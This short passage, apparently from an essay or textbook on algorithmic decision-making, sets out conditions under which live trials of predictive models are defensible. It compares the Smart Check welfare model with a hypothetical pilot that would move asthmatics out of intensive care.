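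A live trial is easiest to defend when the model has passed every test that puts nobody at risk, experts still disagree about whether it will help, and the team can undo most of the harm if it doesn't. Smart Check arguably met the first two conditions and partly met the third, since the city could still pay any benefits that were delayed. A pilot that moved asthmatics out of intensive care would meet none of them, because any doctor shown the patients the model rated low-risk would object, and the team could not undo any deaths that resulted.
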